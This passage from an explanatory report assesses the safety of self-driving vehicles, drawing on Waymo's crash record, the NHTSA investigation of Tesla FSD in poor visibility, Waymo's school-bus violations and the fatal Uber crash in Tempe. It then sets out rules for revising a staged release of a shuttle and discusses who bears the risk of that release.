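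Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several criticisms of such comparisons. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Other critics object that Waymo's new, expensively equipped cars are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies can use aggregate safety figures in publicity to play down unusual failures.

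The objection about old cars matters when judging whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters much less to someone crossing the road, who benefits from a car that stops, whatever the reason. Koopman's point is harder to answer, because a low average can hide a serious weakness in one situation. An assessor also can't calculate a perception miss rate from the crash record, because the record doesn't include the total number of encounters or the misses that hurt nobody. It also includes crashes that perception could hardly have prevented. In the one fatal case in federal data from June 2025 to May 2026, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car.

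### Tesla in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from the system and rely on cameras alone. As part of the change, it introduced a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

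NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under review.

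These findings point to a shared cause for the perception failure and the monitor failure. Human supervision was supposed to catch both, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, suggests that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle. A driver who gets no warning has to judge the road herself at every moment, which is hard when the car normally drives well.

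Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company couldn't identify crashes consistently because of limits in its internal data, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes therefore don't give a reliable crash rate, even with the monthly mileage that NHTSA has requested.

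Nobody outside Tesla can yet say whether the task is impossible with these cameras or the software makes poor use of them. Tesla claims that its "direct photon counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare. If so, the cameras had recorded enough information and the older software failed to extract it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars. In a letter of July 2026, it asked for test results, the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a list of conditions the system cannot recognise. An assessor would want the same information about the shuttle before its release.

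Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation was still open in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Releasing at that scale loses the main advantage of starting small, because any weakness is already in millions of cars when the first crashes reveal it.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and showing its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then set off again too early. Their software includes a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road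 users' intentions, it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

According to this account, perception worked and the failure was in prediction and planning. An update introduced the failure, so Waymo could not have found it in the millions of miles driven with earlier versions. The company identified the first case on 22 September, finished fixing the fleet on 17 November and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

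Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, examined a case that occurred on 12 January in daylight and clear weather. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

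The August update does not explain this case. The software evidently could not determine by itself whether the signals were active, which is a perception problem, and it then got the wrong answer from human supervision. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo had also met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". Recognising the signals may therefore have been harder than the recall report suggests, though the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, so the rule is evidently not easy for people to follow either.

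In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour considerably and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but school buses hardly run in the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

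### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by such a car. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), separates the failures unusually clearly.

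The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, a car travels 109 metres in that time, and it can stop in about 32 metres by braking at 6 metres per second squared. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements with each switch, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The sensors had recorded enough information, but the developers had defined the task too narrowly, without providing for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

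When the planning software finally calculated that a collision was imminent, it held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to avoid needless stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The test driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

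Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, and the driver received three years' probation in 2023 after pleading guilty to endangerment. The case is still relevant to any plan that relies on a person at the wheel. If the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 20,000 and the shuttle encounters two an hour, a full-time supervisor would work about five years, on average, before the first miss. Few people could stay alert that long, so the makers need two people on board, a camera that checks where the supervisor is looking, or short shifts.

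### Revising the assessment

After an incident, the assessor first has to find out which part of the system failed. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. Waymo says that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is right, a better detector using the same sensors would not have helped. It is still unclear whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school, and NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave there.

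For the shuttle, the makers and the assessor could agree on these responses before the first stage.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A miss with a cause on the list | The miss rate | Return to the previous stage and recalculate |
| A miss with a new cause | The list, and every test based on it | As above, with an independent check of the list |
| A miss with no warning from the monitor | The monitor's catch rate | Recalculate the safety case with a lower one |
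| A failure the makers thought they had fixed | Their understanding of its cause | Withdraw from the condition until they can reproduce the failure |
| New software, sensors or streets | Whether the old record still applies | Repeat an earlier stage |

A single miss should stop the expansion, but it does not prove that the shuttle is inadequate. If the true rate were exactly the permitted one in two million, the chance of at least one miss in the first million encounters at 20 km/h would still be 39 percent. The chance of three or more would be only 1.4 percent, so a third miss would be good reason to reject the claim.

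A failed fix should lower confidence more than the makers may expect. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that a fix works. If it works, there is a 5 percent chance of another such incident in the next three months, and if it doesn't, there is an 80 percent chance. After one more incident, her confidence should fall to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36 percent

Withdrawing from a condition requires less evidence than entering it. Suppose 10 percent of the shuttle's encounters happen on rainy nights, but three of its first four misses happened on them. If rain made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.4 percent. But the makers could have looked at 50 other conditions, and a coincidence like this in at least one of them would not be very surprising. They should withdraw the shuttle from rainy nights anyway, because a few weeks without that service would do less harm than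 another miss, and use the time to stage encounters in the rain.

In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off buses. A car can follow that restriction by checking the time, without having to recognize a school bus. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company had done so. The district was still asking Waymo to stop in January 2026. Waymo had evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers overall, but no comparable evidence that its fix for school buses worked, so it had a strong reason to pause during those hours.

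Withdrawals can also accumulate until little is left of the service. The makers should conclude that the task is beyond the present design in any of these cases:

- People who watch the recordings can't find the missed pedestrians by 8 metres, and measurements confirm that none of the sensors recorded a usable trace.
- The miss rate has fallen more slowly than the makers forecast over several rounds of improvement, and even their most optimistic curve does not reach the target within the project's budget.
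- Each repair removes a known cause, but the share of misses with new causes does not fall.
- The conditions that remain no longer include the trips the town is paying for, such as those from the last train.

The first finding means the makers have to change the sensors, the lighting or the speed. Under the second and third, a better method may exist, so the makers could keep the slow service running while they look for one. The fourth concerns the contract more than the detector, and the town should decide whether a partial service is worth having.

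### Who bears the risk of learning

The main ethical objection to staged release is that it experiments on members of the public without their consent. Passengers choose to board the shuttle, and its makers profit if it succeeds, but a woman crossing the road gains little and may be the one the detector misses because of her dark coat. The Austin district could ask Waymo to keep away from its buses, but the company could refuse. Even when the average risk is low, it may be highest for the people the detector recognizes least reliably, such as children or wheelchair users.

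Defenders of early release reply that delay also kills people, since human drivers cause serious crashes every day. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are far better. Early release saved more lives in the long run in nearly all the futures they modelled. Waymo's figures can be used to estimate how many crashes a delay might now leave unprevented. At its benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers covering 200 million miles a year would have 42 serious crashes, and a 95 percent reduction would prevent about 40 of them.

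The true number is probably lower, because the cars often drive empty between trips and people would not drive those extra miles themselves. More importantly, the argument works only if the system is already safer than what it replaces. Waymo has reasonable evidence that its system is safer on city streets without snow. The shuttle's makers have no such evidence before their first stage, so they don't know whether a delay would increase or reduce deaths. Without the shuttle, passengers might take a taxi with a careful driver or walk three kilometres along an unlit road, and the town would have to estimate the risks of both before it could claim that waiting was dangerous.

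The reply therefore supports expanding a service with a good record into similar conditions much better than it supports a first release or a move into new conditions. In those two cases, the operator can keep the risk to bystanders low by limiting speed and supervising the service, compensate anyone it injures without disputing fault, and publish its misses as well as its crashes. The town could also let the hospital and the schools along the route suspend the service at their gates, so that people exposed to the risk have some control over it.
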